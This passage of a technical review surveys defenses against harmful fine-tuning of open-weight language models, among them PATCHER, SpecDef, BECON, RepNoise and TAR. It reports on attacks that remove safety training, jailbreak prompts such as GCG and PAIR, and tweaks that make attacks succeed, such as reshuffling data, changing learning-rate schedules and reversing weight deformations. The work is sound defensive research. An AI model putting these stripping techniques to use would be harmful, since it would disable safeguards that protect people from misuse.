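- The learning rate is below both 1/M_h and 1/(M_f G), and the true gradient is not zero.

The bound gets tighter as the simulated attack approaches the length of the real one. If σ is below 1, a small enough training step will lower the alignment loss after the attack. But the proposition does not guarantee that σ is below 1, that the loss becomes low, or that the model refuses. It also does not cover attacks with other data or learning rates, or the AdamW optimizer used in the experiments.

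The bound also cannot explain why lengthening the simulated attacks helped so much. PATCHER gave little protection with 50-step simulated attacks and improved quickly as their length rose to 300. Against a real attack of 2,000 steps, going from 50 to 300 reduces T_test − T_train only from 1,950 to 1,700, so the first-order bound falls by at most 13% for any values of the constants. Even if the simulated attack were as long as the real one, the term M_h T_test would remain. This term comes from dropping the product of Hessians and grows with the length of the real attack.

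The third assumption becomes harder to meet as the defense improves. If the alignment loss stays near its minimum throughout the attack, its gradient is close to zero, while the harmful gradient may still be large. In that case G must be large, which makes the bound loose when PATCHER works best.

Proposition 2 concerns reuse. It assumes that the simulated and real attacks have the same length T, and that the defender computes δ once at θ₀ and then takes k steps along −∇f(θ + δ). It keeps the smoothness assumptions and requires η to be below 1/M_h and 1/M_f. It also requires that

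[ (1 + ηM_h)^T − 1 ] × [ (1 − ηM_f)^(−k) − 1 ] < 1

Then

σ ≤ B + η² M_h M_f T k + terms of order η³

where B = (1 − ηM_h)^(−T) − 1 does not depend on k. PATCHER's developers conclude that reuse adds little error, because its term contains η².

However, this holds only for a small enough η with T and k fixed. For small η, B is about ηM_h T, so the reuse term is about ηM_f k times as large as B. With η = 0.00001 and k = 1,000, that ratio is about 0.01M_f, and the two terms are about equal if M_f is 100. The proposition gives no estimate of M_f, so a developer cannot use it to decide how long to reuse an attack vector. It also covers only training at θ + δ (α = 1), a setting that made PATCHER unstable in practice.

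### Attacks on all the weights

Most tests of Vaccine and Booster had used LoRA attacks. The PATCHER paper compared these defenses with TAR and PATCHER under full-parameter fine-tuning. Its experiments first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests, then applied each defense. The attacker then fine-tuned each defended model for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 math problems.

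The table shows attack success rates, averaged over five runs. AdvBench, BeaverTails and HEx-PHI are sets of harmful test prompts. The harmful training examples came from BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF or Toxic-DPO.

| Method | BeaverTails attack, AdvBench (%) | BeaverTails attack, BeaverTails (%) | BeaverTails attack, HEx-PHI (%) | PKU-SafeRLHF attack, AdvBench (%) | Toxic-DPO attack, AdvBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
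| SFT | 56.0 | 38.8 | 58.6 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
| Vaccine | 72.6 | 48.5 | 71.7 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 43.4 | 63.9 | 68.2 | 77.7 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 79.6 | 93.5 | 92.1 | 97.0 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 18.1 | 26.5 | 37.1 | 71.4 |

PATCHER reduced attack success by more than half on every test set after the BeaverTails attack. Its simulated attacks used other examples from BeaverTails, so it had been trained against this kind of attack. After the Toxic-DPO attack, its advantage over SFT on AdvBench shrank from 38 points to 5, which is within the variation between runs, but it still lowered attack success on HEx-PHI from 71.1% to 57.3%.

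Vaccine was worse than SFT in every column, and Booster was about the same or worse. PATCHER's developers ran these baselines themselves, but they tuned both, trying eight perturbation sizes for Vaccine. The simulated step they chose for Booster, 0.02, was about a twentieth as long as one early step of the full-parameter attack, so Booster's failure here is unsurprising.

The comparison with TAR is much less fair. TAR was trained for only 250 updates, with batches of four, while the other methods had 15,000 updates. The weight on its defender's loss was 4.0, compared with 0.1 in Tamirisa and colleagues' own refusal experiments. TAR normally starts from a model that already has a safeguard, but this one had no safety training. With Llama3-8B, PATCHER's developers used the published TAR model, which did better than SFT on AdvBench (80.8% compared with 90.7%) and HEx-PHI but worse on BeaverTails.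 The 91.2% in the table is probably due more to poor training than to a weakness in long simulated attacks.

PATCHER's advantage also depends heavily on the judge. Qwen3-Max, the judge behind the table, gave average rates of 51.1% for SFT and 20.9% for PATCHER after the BeaverTails attack, a reduction of 59%. Four other language models judged the same comparison:

| Judge | SFT, average (%) | PATCHER, average (%) | Reduction |
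|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 51.1 | 20.9 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6 | 16.9 | 22% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4 | 15.7 | 27% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 13.5 | 10.2 | 24% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 26% |

PATCHER remained the best method under every judge, but it beat SFT by only 3 to 6 points. The judges' results differed mostly on the SFT model, whose rate fell by more than half with each of the other judges. A student also labeled a sample of answers by hand and agreed with 74% to 81% of the harmful labels from the main judge, Qwen3-Max, so that judge is usable but makes many errors.

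Models trained with PATCHER could still learn from users' fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on mixtures that included general instructions, the PATCHER model scored 41.9% on MMLU, compared with 35.7% for the SFT model, and followed instructions about as well.

### Attack length, reuse and α

Lengthening the simulated attack beyond 300 steps brought diminishing returns. A longer simulation on the defender's data may diverge from the path a real attacker's data would produce. Extra steps hardly helped in adversarial weight perturbation, where a fixed bound limited the size of the perturbation. PATCHER has no such bound, so more steps can move the weights further.

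Reusing the attack vector for less time improved protection:

| Updates per attack vector | AdvBench (%) | BeaverTails (%) | HEx-PHI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.8 | 13.9 | 16.6 |
| 500 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 (default) | 18.2 | 18.1 | 26.5 |

The PATCHER paper cites the similarity of the first two rows as support for Proposition 2. The default is clearly worse than either. If the total number of updates stays at 15,000, using each vector for 500 updates takes 2.6 gradients per update instead of 2.3. This 13% increase in computation reduces attack success on AdvBench by 40%, so 500 looks like a better default.

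Raising α from 0.1 to 1 steadily lowered attack success and hardly affected accuracy on math problems. But at α = 1, where no term protects the released weights, training became unstable and the model sometimes wrote incoherent answers.

### Larger models and different attacks

PATCHER also helped larger models, but its relative effect was smaller. After the BeaverTails attack, it lowered AdvBench attack success from 56.2% to 33.1% for Qwen3-4B (a 41% relative reduction) and from 90.7% to 56.4% for Llama3-8B (38%). The relative reduction for the 1.5-billion-parameter model was 68%. These models come from different families, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

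More training steps on the same 1,000 examples did not close the gap between PATCHER and SFT, but more examples weakened the defense. In the relearning experiments, SAM also resisted repeated texts better than new ones. PATCHER's developers suggest that larger datasets produce noisier and more varied attack paths, which the simulated attacks cover less well. Weakness against larger datasets is a serious limit for models with public weights, since an attacker can easily find more than 200 harmful examples.

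The developers also changed the attack in ways that someone who knew about PATCHER might try. The table shows attack success averaged over the three test sets:

| Attack | SFT (%) | PATCHER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 51.1 | 20.9 |
| Gradual increase of the learning rate at the start | 38.9 | 23.9 |
| General instructions instead of math problems | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Five times the learning rate | 79.9 | 64.4 |
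| RMSProp optimizer | 55.7 | 44.9 |
| Muon optimizer | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| All harmless data first, then all harmful data | 44.5 | 30.8 |
| DPO, then ordinary fine-tuning | 40.7 | 42.1 |
| 200 steps of unlearning refusals, then ordinary fine-tuning | 21.3 | 28.1 |

PATCHER's lead was 30 points against the default attack but at most 16 against any other, partly because SFT did unusually badly against the default attack. Lowering the attack's initial learning rate alone reduced SFT's score by 12 points.

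The last two attacks removed PATCHER's advantage. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning raises the probability of harmful answers, but DPO also directly lowers the probability of refusals. PATCHER's training did not prepare the model for this because its attack vectors come only from ordinary fine-tuning. During the DPO attack, the probability that PATCHER assigned to safe answers fell sharply after 500 steps. A second DPO attack with a different setting gave almost the same result, 46.8% for SFT and 44.6% for PATCHER. Adding DPO to the simulated attacks might help, as adding new kinds of attack helped TAR, but an attacker can still choose a kind that the training did not include.

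LoRA attacks with the default learning rate hardly worked against SFT or PATCHER. With five times that rate and rank 32, they succeeded 67.5% of the time against SFT, 62.7% against Booster and 61.0% against PATCHER. PATCHER's accuracy on math problems was only 16.6% after LoRA fine-tuning at the default rate, compared with 29.6% after full-parameter fine-tuning. The low accuracy is probably not specific to PATCHER, because the SFT model, which was not trained against weight changes, reached only 16.0% with LoRA. PATCHER's developers, however, suspect that such training makes low-rank updates less effective.

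### Adversarial prompts

The PATCHER paper also tests whether the defended models resist prompts meant to bypass refusals. GCG searches for a string of text to add to the request, ICA adds examples of harmful answers to the prompt, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the request. The comparison includes latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs hidden activations.

| Prompt attack | SFT (%) | Vaccine (%) | Booster (%) | TAR (%) | LAT (%) | PATCHER (%) |
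|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 53.5 | 85.0 | 44.0 | 67.5 | 47.0 | 15.0 |
| ICA | 12.0 | 52.5 | 9.0 | 40.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| PAIR | 95.5 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 100.0 | 55.0 | 53.5 |

PATCHER had the lowest rate against every attack, although it never trained on altered prompts. It did about as well as LAT against PAIR and much better against GCG.

PATCHER's developers suggest that training against strong weight changes makes a model less sensitive to shifts in its embeddings. The linear-layer identity implies that a weight change does shift the embeddings, but Vaccine trains directly on shifted embeddings and did worse than SFT against all three kinds of prompt. Training with PATCHER may also have made the model refuse more readily in general, which would lower all three rates. A test on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones could distinguish the two explanations. Against PAIR, the PATCHER-trained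 model still gave a harmful answer more than half the time.

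## Raising curvature to slow harmful fine-tuning

Booster leaves an attacker only a small gradient on the harmful loss. Other defenses make the harmful loss curve sharply in some directions and very little in others. A learning rate small enough for the sharply curved directions makes slow progress along the flat ones, which slows gradient descent overall.

### The condition number

A loss's curvatures are the singular values of its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors along its principal directions. The condition number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value:

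κ = σ_max / σ_min

The loss ½(4w₁² + w₂²) has κ = 4. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies w₁ by 1 − 4η and w₂ by 1 − η. If η exceeds 0.5, w₁ overshoots further at every step and training diverges, so the steep direction limits progress in the shallow one. The best fixed learning rate, η = 0.4, multiplies w₁ by −0.6 and w₂ by 0.6 at each step.

On any quadratic loss, the best fixed learning rate is 2/(σ_max + σ_min). In the worst case, each step then multiplies the distance to the minimum by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). Cutting the distance a hundredfold takes about 23 steps at κ = 10 and about 2,300 at κ = 1,000.

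Language models are not quadratic, and a large κ is normal for them. *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the Hessians of modern networks typically have a few very large singular values and many much smaller ones. Fine-tuning still works, partly because optimizers such as AdamW rescale the step for each weight.

### Condition-number immunization

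Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, worked out the idea for a simple attack called linear probing. The attacker keeps the released feature extractor fixed and trains only a linear classifier on its outputs, using squared error. The extractor is also linear and multiplies each input by a square matrix θ. If the rows of X are the harmful inputs, the classifier's Hessian is

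H(θ) = θᵀKθ, where K = XᵀX

The curvature does not depend on the labels, so the developer can control it through θ alone. An immunized model has a much larger κ on the harmful task than the raw inputs would give. On the legitimate task, its κ is no larger than the raw inputs would give, and its performance is about the same.

Whether such a θ exists depends on the data. Suppose K is diag(4, 1) for the legitimate task and diag(1, 4) for the harmful one. Halving the first feature gives diag(1, 1) and diag(0.25, 4), so κ falls from 4 to 1 on the legitimate task and rises from 4 to 16 on the harmful one. If both tasks had K = diag(4, 1), the same change would make both easier. In general, no θ can achieve both goals when the two data matrices have the same principal directions in the same order.

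The method adds two regularizers to the ordinary loss on the legitimate task:

- R_ill = 1 / ( ½ mean(σᵢ²) − ½σ_min² ), applied to the harmful Hessian
- R_well = ½σ_max² − ½ mean(σᵢ²), applied to the legitimate Hessian

Lowering R_well brings the largest singular value closer to the rest. A gradient step on R_ill shrinks the smallest singular value and enlarges all the others by a common factor, so κ rises. Zheng and colleagues prove this for small enough steps if the smallest singular value is unique. They also prove the corresponding decrease in κ for R_well. Training updates θ rather than H, and multiplying each regularizer's gradient by K⁻¹ preserves the guarantees.

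Each guarantee covers only one regularizer. Training combines the gradients of both regularizers with the gradient of the ordinary loss, and nothing ensures that the sum still moves both condition numbers in the intended direction. The theory also excludes attacks that train the feature extractor, such as LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning.

The method worked as intended in the linear experiments. On a dataset of house sales, predicting lot area was the legitimate task and predicting sale price stood in for the harmful one. The method raised κ 19-fold for the harmful task and lowered it 19-fold for the legitimate one. R_ill alone raised κ 90-fold for the harmful task and 72-fold for the legitimate one, which would have made both tasks hard.

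The effect was smaller in deep networks, where Zheng and colleagues could only estimate κ from groups of 100 images. With car recognition as the harmful task, κ rose 2.4-fold for the image classifier ResNet-18 and 7.9-fold for a vision transformer. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.2% to 62.4% for ResNet-18 but rose from 81.8% to 82.8% for the transformer. If the number of training steps grows in proportion to κ, the attacker needs about two to eight times as many. That is a modest obstacle for someone training only a classifier.

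The method has not transferred well to language models. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, the paper that introduces BECON, adapted it to Llama2-7B. After fine-tuning on data that was 20% harmful, the harmful score was 38.6% on sentiment classification, 38.0% on news and 27.8% on math, higher than the 36.3%, 34.6% and 23.9% with SFT.

### Spectral deformation

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces spectral deformation (SpecDef), which raises curvature by editing the weights directly, without training. SpecDef relies on the fact that rescaling weights can raise the curvature without changing the function, as in the earlier example (w₁w₂ − 1)².

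SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a factor α. An added linear layer next to each matrix cancels the change, so the model's outputs stay the same. The main experiments scaled 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Accuracy on five benchmarks changed by at most one point, even when α was one billion.

The link to curvature is a lower bound. Blocks of a network's Hessian contain its weight matrices as factors, so the Hessian's largest singular value is at least

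(largest singular value of the weight matrix) × (terms from the rest of the network) × (alignment)

The alignment term measures how well the principal directions of the factors line up. The bound is weak when they line up badly. Changing several layers and singular values makes them more likely to line up well.

Higher curvature forces the attacker to lower the learning rate. Many language models learn nothing at rates below about 10⁻⁶, because the updates become too small to matter numerically. If the curvature is high enough, every learning rate large enough to have an effect makes training diverge. This argument is more convincing than the convergence bounds that Rosati and colleagues also cite. Those bounds give a number of steps that is enough for training to converge, and although higher curvature raises that number, training may still need fewer steps.

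The table shows harmful fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B. Training stopped when more than 60% of answers were harmful or when the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had doubled. Each entry gives the average number of steps and the final share of harmful answers over three runs.

| α | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Learning rate 10⁻⁵ | Runs that broke down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defense) | 293 steps, 62% | 63 steps, 65% | None |
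| 1,000 | 33 steps, 67% | 13 steps, 62% | Some |
| 10,000 | 13 steps, 62% | 10 steps, 27% | Some |
| 1,000,000 | 10 steps, 4% | 10 steps, 3% | All |

Harmful training failed completely at α = 1,000,000 rather than slowing down, and it apparently became faster at α = 1,000. Rosati and colleagues expect this speedup with adaptive optimizers, because SpecDef also enlarges the gradients, which speeds up training as long as the steps do not diverge. A developer who chooses too small an α may therefore help the attacker.

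The α required also depends on the task. When Llama-3.1-8B had unlearned dangerous biology, α = 10,000 was enough to make relearning break down in every run at five learning rates. In an image generator that had unlearned Van Gogh's style, the same α gave clear protection at a learning rate of 10⁻³ but none at 10⁻⁶. Raising α to one billion gave protection at every rate tested. Three optimizers that take curvature into account (Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon) did not overcome the protection when α was large enough.

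SpecDef blocks harmless fine-tuning as well, since the higher curvature affects every loss. It therefore gives up trainability.

### The limit on spectral deformation

Under mild assumptions about the data and the network's nonlinear parts, Rosati and colleagues prove that only the weight matrices can raise the largest curvature without limit. They then prove that an attacker who understands the defense can restore fast training with overhead that is linear in model size. The result covers a broad class of methods that slow training by raising curvature, so choosing the weights differently would not avoid it.

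In a test that applied SpecDef to every layer of a model with 360 million parameters, making the model trainable again took about four times as many parameters at α = 100,000 and ten times as many at α = 10 million. In the slowest case, a training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. These increases might deter a casual user but not a well-funded attacker, who would otherwise have to train a comparable model from scratch. Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend such methods against accidental misuse but say they cannot guarantee security.

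### Why a large condition number is not enough

A large κ leaves the attacker a fast route if the harmful loss is steep at the released weights. Suppose that loss is

h = ½(100w₁² + 0.01w₂²)

so κ = 10,000. At (0.2, 0) the loss is 2 and the gradient has length 20. One step with η = 0.01 brings the loss to zero. At (0, 20) the loss is also 2, but the gradient has length 0.2. The same step leaves the loss at 1.9996, and halving it takes about 3,500 steps. A much larger η would help, but above 0.02 the slightest error in w₁ grows at every step.

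*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* turns this into a bound. Let gap_t be the harmful loss after t steps minus its lowest possible value, and g_i the gradient at step i. For κ above 2 and a learning rate between 1/(κσ_max) and 2/σ_max,

gap_{t+1} ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^{3(t+1)} gap₀ − c Σ (1 − 1/κ)^{3(t−i)} ‖g_i‖²

where c = (η − 1/(κσ_max))(1 − 1/κ²) and the sum runs from i = 0 to t. (The published version starts at i = 1, but the bound then fails at (0.2, 0), and the recursion in the proof includes the first gradient.) After one step from (0, 20), the bound guarantees a gap of at least 1.9990. From (0.2, 0), it gives −2.0, which excludes nothing.

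The bound stays high only if κ is large and the gradients are small, so the paper concludes that a large κ is necessary but not sufficient. It is necessary because an attacker facing small gradients but a low κ can compensate by raising the learning rate. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss and gradient descent on the whole dataset, so it motivates a method for language models but does not guarantee that the method works.

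A model can have a small harmful gradient without having nearly learned the harmful task. A convex loss can exceed its minimum by as much as ‖g‖²/(2σ_min), which at (0, 20) is 0.04/0.02 = 2. When σ_min is small, the gradient can therefore be small even where the loss is far above its minimum. Before any attack, Llama2-7B had a harmful score of 0.7% with BECON and 0.8% with SFT, so BECON had not made the model compliant.

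### BECON

BECON trains for small harmful gradients and a large κ together:

minimize over w: f(w) + λ₁P(w) + λ₂ min_k ‖g_k‖² − λ₃ max_k ‖g_k‖²

Here f is the alignment loss. The plateau term P is the drop in harmful loss after one simulated harmful step, as in Booster, but it gives more weight to the examples whose loss changes most:

P(w) = Σ aᵢ [ hᵢ(w) − hᵢ(w − ρg/‖g‖) ]

where aᵢ is proportional to exp(|change in hᵢ| / τ). The experiments use ρ = 0.1, τ = 0.5 and λ₁ = 5.

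The last two terms are a proxy for κ, which nobody can compute for a whole language model. BECON splits each batch of 16 harmful examples into four groups and computes the average gradient g_k of each. These four gradients define a rough approximation of the Hessian. The length of the longest gradient gives a lower bound on the approximation's largest singular value, and the length of the shortest gives an upper bound on its smallest nonzero singular value. Widening the gap between the two lengths therefore tends to raise κ.

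This approximation covers at most four directions among millions. The last term also works against the plateau term because it increases the norm of one group's harmful gradient. The only direct check was on a single LoRA module of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. There, σ_max rose and σ_min fell during training, as intended.

The main experiments repeat Antibody's setup, in which users fine-tune on 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful. The table gives harmful scores:

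| Model and task | SFT (%) | Booster (%) | BECON (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, sentiment | 36.3 | 14.3 | 11.2 |
| Llama2-7B, news | 34.6 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama2-7B, math | 23.9 | 9.1 | 3.7 |
| Gemma2-9B, sentiment | 40.8 | 28.5 | 16.2 |
| Gemma2-9B, news | 39.9 | 19.2 | 4.2 |
| Gemma2-9B, math | 32.1 | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2-7B, sentiment | 33.9 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2-7B, news | 31.0 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
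| Qwen2-7B, math | 14.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

BECON improved on Booster in eight of nine cases, by a wide margin on Gemma2-9B and by less than a point on Qwen2-7B. Accuracy on the users' tasks was about the same. BECON also kept harmful scores below 3% on all three tasks when the harmful examples came from a different dataset and made up 10% of the data.

Removing parts of the objective gives a less tidy picture than the theory. These harmful scores are for Llama2-7B:

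| Terms added to SFT | Sentiment (%) | News (%) | Math (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 34.6 | 23.9 |
| κ terms only | 12.5 | 13.6 | 20.1 |
| Plateau term only | 13.1 | 15.9 | 10.4 |
| Both (BECON) | 11.2 | 13.6 | 3.7 |

The combination clearly beats both parts only on math, the task used for the paper's main ablation. In a second table, the plateau term alone scores 8.9% on math. On the other two tasks, the κ terms alone produced almost all of the effect, although in theory a large κ is not enough. For Qwen3-4B on math, they did better alone (3.1%) than with the plateau term (4.8%). The κ terms use the harmful gradients as their measure of curvature and may work partly by changing those gradients, so these results cannot show that conditioning itself protects the model.

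The advantage over Booster disappears when the attacker has the weights. In this test, the attacker trained Llama2-7B with LoRA on harmful data only:

| Epochs of harmful training | Vaccine (%) | Booster (%) | BECON (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 30.0 | 24.3 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 48.8 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 59.4 | 51.9 | 52.5 |

Raising the learning rate had a similar effect. After five epochs, BECON's harmful score was 1.0% at a learning rate of 0.00001 but 47.9% at 0.0001. The paper also reports scores below 6% after full-parameter attacks with 100 harmful examples, but does not compare them with those of an undefended model.

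BECON reduced some of the model's general abilities. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions, and from 59.0% to 55.3% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, while general knowledge hardly changed.

### Searching for weights that resist training

Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, doubt that any method of raising curvature can work against an informed attacker. Known ways to rescale weights without changing the model's outputs follow simple patterns, which the attacker can recognize and reverse. Training the model to be badly conditioned is "self-defeating", they argue, because the developer must use gradient descent to find weights that resist gradient descent.

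They tested the second claim on a small network for handwritten digits, rewarding high total curvature while penalizing any change in the outputs. Across 29 penalty strengths and three learning rates, no run reached high curvature while preserving the network's function, although a simple rescaling shows that weights with both properties exist.

The test is limited as evidence against BECON because it required the network to keep all its outputs unchanged, whereas BECON only has to keep the alignment loss low, and because it measured total curvature instead of κ. Sakamoto and colleagues also propose a rival defense, which replaces parts of the model with deep, narrow networks that need much more memory to train. Each training step uses more resources, and standard fine-tuning recipes can become unstable, which may also increase the number of steps. Like SpecDef, this defense makes harmless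 fine-tuning harder too.

### How this fits with flatness

Vaccine and sharpness-aware unlearning aim for flatness, while the methods here aim for high curvature. The conflict is mostly one of wording, because the methods shape different losses and different properties of them:

| Method | Loss it shapes | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Alignment loss | Less worst-case rise when embeddings shift |
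| Sharpness-aware unlearning | Forget loss | Less worst-case rise when weights shift |
| Booster, Antibody | Harmful loss | Smaller gradient |
| Condition-number immunization | Harmful loss of a linear classifier | Larger κ |
| SpecDef | Every loss | Larger maximum curvature |
| BECON | Harmful loss | Smaller gradient and larger κ |

A model can have a flat alignment loss and a badly conditioned harmful loss at the same weights, since the two are different functions. Even a single loss can be flat by one definition and sharp by another. At (0, 20) in the example above, a weight change of length 0.1 can raise the harmful loss by 0.50 but lower it by only 0.02. This point is sharp by SAM's definition, which measures the rise, but flat by Antibody's, which measures the fall that the defender cares about.

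BECON offers some evidence that the two goals are compatible in a real model. When the weights of the defended models were moved in random directions, the average safety margin was 31.8 for BECON and 18.8 for Booster, where higher is safer. Adding the κ terms therefore did not make safe behavior more fragile, at least in random directions.

SpecDef raises the curvature of every loss, including the alignment loss, so small changes to the weights can ruin the model's good behavior along with its other abilities. When Rosati and colleagues stored the weights of a model deformed this way at lower precision, the model became numerically unstable.

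Raising curvature can also undo protection that relies on small gradients. Rosati and colleagues found that earlier defenses, including TAR and unlearning with SAM, left the singular values of the weights close to those of the original model. Those defenses seemed to work through directions in which the harmful loss happened to be flat. Moderately increasing the curvature, without changing the outputs, removed much of this protection. The model unlearned with NPO and SAM had reached only 41% on the biology questions after 510 steps of relearning, but after the change it passed 60% in about 70 steps.

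## Independent tests of the defenses and of flatness as a measure of safety

Most of the tests described so far were run by the developers of the defense being tested or of a competing one, as with PATCHER's re-runs of rival defenses. Researchers with no defense of their own in the comparison have since repeated some of the attacks and found that minor choices, even the order of the training examples, can determine whether a defense appears to work.

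### Rerunning RepNoise and TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, attacked TAR and an earlier defense, RepNoise. They used the weights the developers released and mostly kept to the kinds of attack the developers said their defenses would resist.

RepNoise, the method in *Representation Noising* (2024), tries to erase harmful information from a model's hidden activations. It minimizes

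R − αh + βN

where R is the ordinary loss on harmless data, h is the harmful loss, and N measures how far the activations on harmful data are from random Gaussian noise. In the original tests, a Llama2-7B-chat model with RepNoise still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

The original code always presented the attack data in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data, changed nothing else, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack.

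The result for TAR was similar. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two 1,000-step attacks failed completely and that a third restored accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to about 45%. With five random seeds per attack, each attack's most successful run exceeded 60%, compared with about 71% before unlearning. For both defenses, the originally reported results fell within the range of the new ones, so they were reproducible but came from too few runs.

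An attacker can repeat an attack until it works. If one run succeeds with probability 0.3, at least one of five independent runs succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. An average over seeds therefore overstates the protection against a persistent attacker.

*Representation Noising*, the paper that introduced RepNoise, had reported some of this variation in an appendix. The model withstood three epochs of an attack with one seed but failed after one epoch with another. An attack at a higher learning rate also succeeded.

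RepNoise was still causing this problem in November 2026. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* had reported a lower harmful score for RepNoise than for its own method, BECON, in two attacks on released weights. In one of these attacks, RepNoise scored 15.7%, 44.4% and 36.9% across three seeds, while BECON stayed between 24.6% and 27.5%. RepNoise scored lower than BECON only with the first seed, which the original comparison had used.

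### Small changes to the attack

Qi and colleagues also made the attack on TAR more reliable by changing its learning rate schedule. One of the original attacks, which raised the learning rate over the first 30 steps and then held it constant, sometimes failed. When they raised the rate over 100 steps and then gradually lowered it, the attack recovered most of the lost accuracy every time, with no extra computation.

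The reason seems to be that TAR makes the gradients extremely large at the start of fine-tuning. With a normal learning rate, the first few updates are so big that they damage the model. Starting with a lower learning rate avoids this, and the loss falls smoothly. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR's protection depends on this early instability. Rosati and colleagues later suggested that it comes instead from directions in which the harmful loss is flat, so it is still unclear why TAR works when it does.

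Attacks were also generally more consistent with the standard Hugging Face trainer than with the developers' own programs. RepNoise's original code computed the loss on padding as well as on the answers. Of RepNoise's test examples, 75.3% also appeared in the data used for training and for the attack, so the original tests provided little evidence about how it performed on unseen questions.

Averaging results across attacks can also hide a weakness. Qi and colleagues counted 28 attacks in the TAR evaluation. Twenty were variations of fine-tuning on the same dataset, and only two used LoRA, which both groups found largely defeats TAR. If two attacks raised accuracy to 70% and the other 26 left it at 25%, the average would be 28%. That would look like near-complete protection, even though an attacker needs only one attack that works.

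### Knowledge that was still there

The first TAR model that Qi and colleagues tested retained knowledge of dangerous biology. The usual test gives the model a bare multiple-choice question and checks which answer letter has the highest probability. TAR scored about 25%, the same as guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the question in the model's normal chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full answers, accuracy rose above 45%.

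TAR's developers then released a second version, after removing biology texts they had found in the retain set, the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities. They asked Qi and colleagues to report results for the new model, and most of the figures here are for that version. Changing the prompt format no longer revealed the knowledge, but the new model often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense.

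It had also lost many other abilities, and it complied with general harmful requests more often than the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Test | Original model (%) | TAR, second version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| Harmful answers (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 32.2 |
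| Harmful answers (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 18.8 |

The TAR paper measured general ability mainly with MMLU, which shows the smallest relative loss of the four ability tests. A single benchmark can therefore badly understate how much a defense reduces a model's general ability.

Even the second version kept the dangerous knowledge in some form. Fine-tuning it on the retain set restored most of its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, although the texts in that set should not have taught it anything about biological weapons. Similarly, training a model defended with RepNoise on just 100 harmless examples for 25 epochs largely restored its tendency to answer harmful questions. If harmless training can restore a behavior, the defense has probably suppressed it rather than removed it.

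### TamperBench

Two defenses are a small sample, and each was tested differently. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defenses. Six attacks train the model on harmful data, using full-parameter fine-tuning, LoRA, several languages or jailbreak prompts. Two train it on harmless data, and one shifts its hidden embeddings while it answers.

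Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. StrongREJECT, an automated judge, rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for compliant, specific and convincing answers. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, measured general ability. For each combination, Hossain and colleagues reported the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10% of its original value.

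This limit excludes attacks that make a model compliant but useless. Without the limit, the most harmful full-parameter fine-tuning setting reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%.

All 21 models failed badly against at least one attack, each with a highest harm score above 0.74. For the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the highest score was between 0.86 and 0.90. Fine-tuning on harmful requests combined with a jailbreak prompt was usually the most damaging attack. Shifting the embeddings did comparatively little harm to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In smaller trials, LoRA fine-tuning also broke models with 32 and 70 billion parameters.

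Of the five defended models, the TAR model showed the clearest improvement. Its worst-case harm score was 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. But before any attack, it scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 0.45. The judge gives vague or unconvincing answers lower harm scores, so some of the TAR model's apparent safety may come from its reduced ability.

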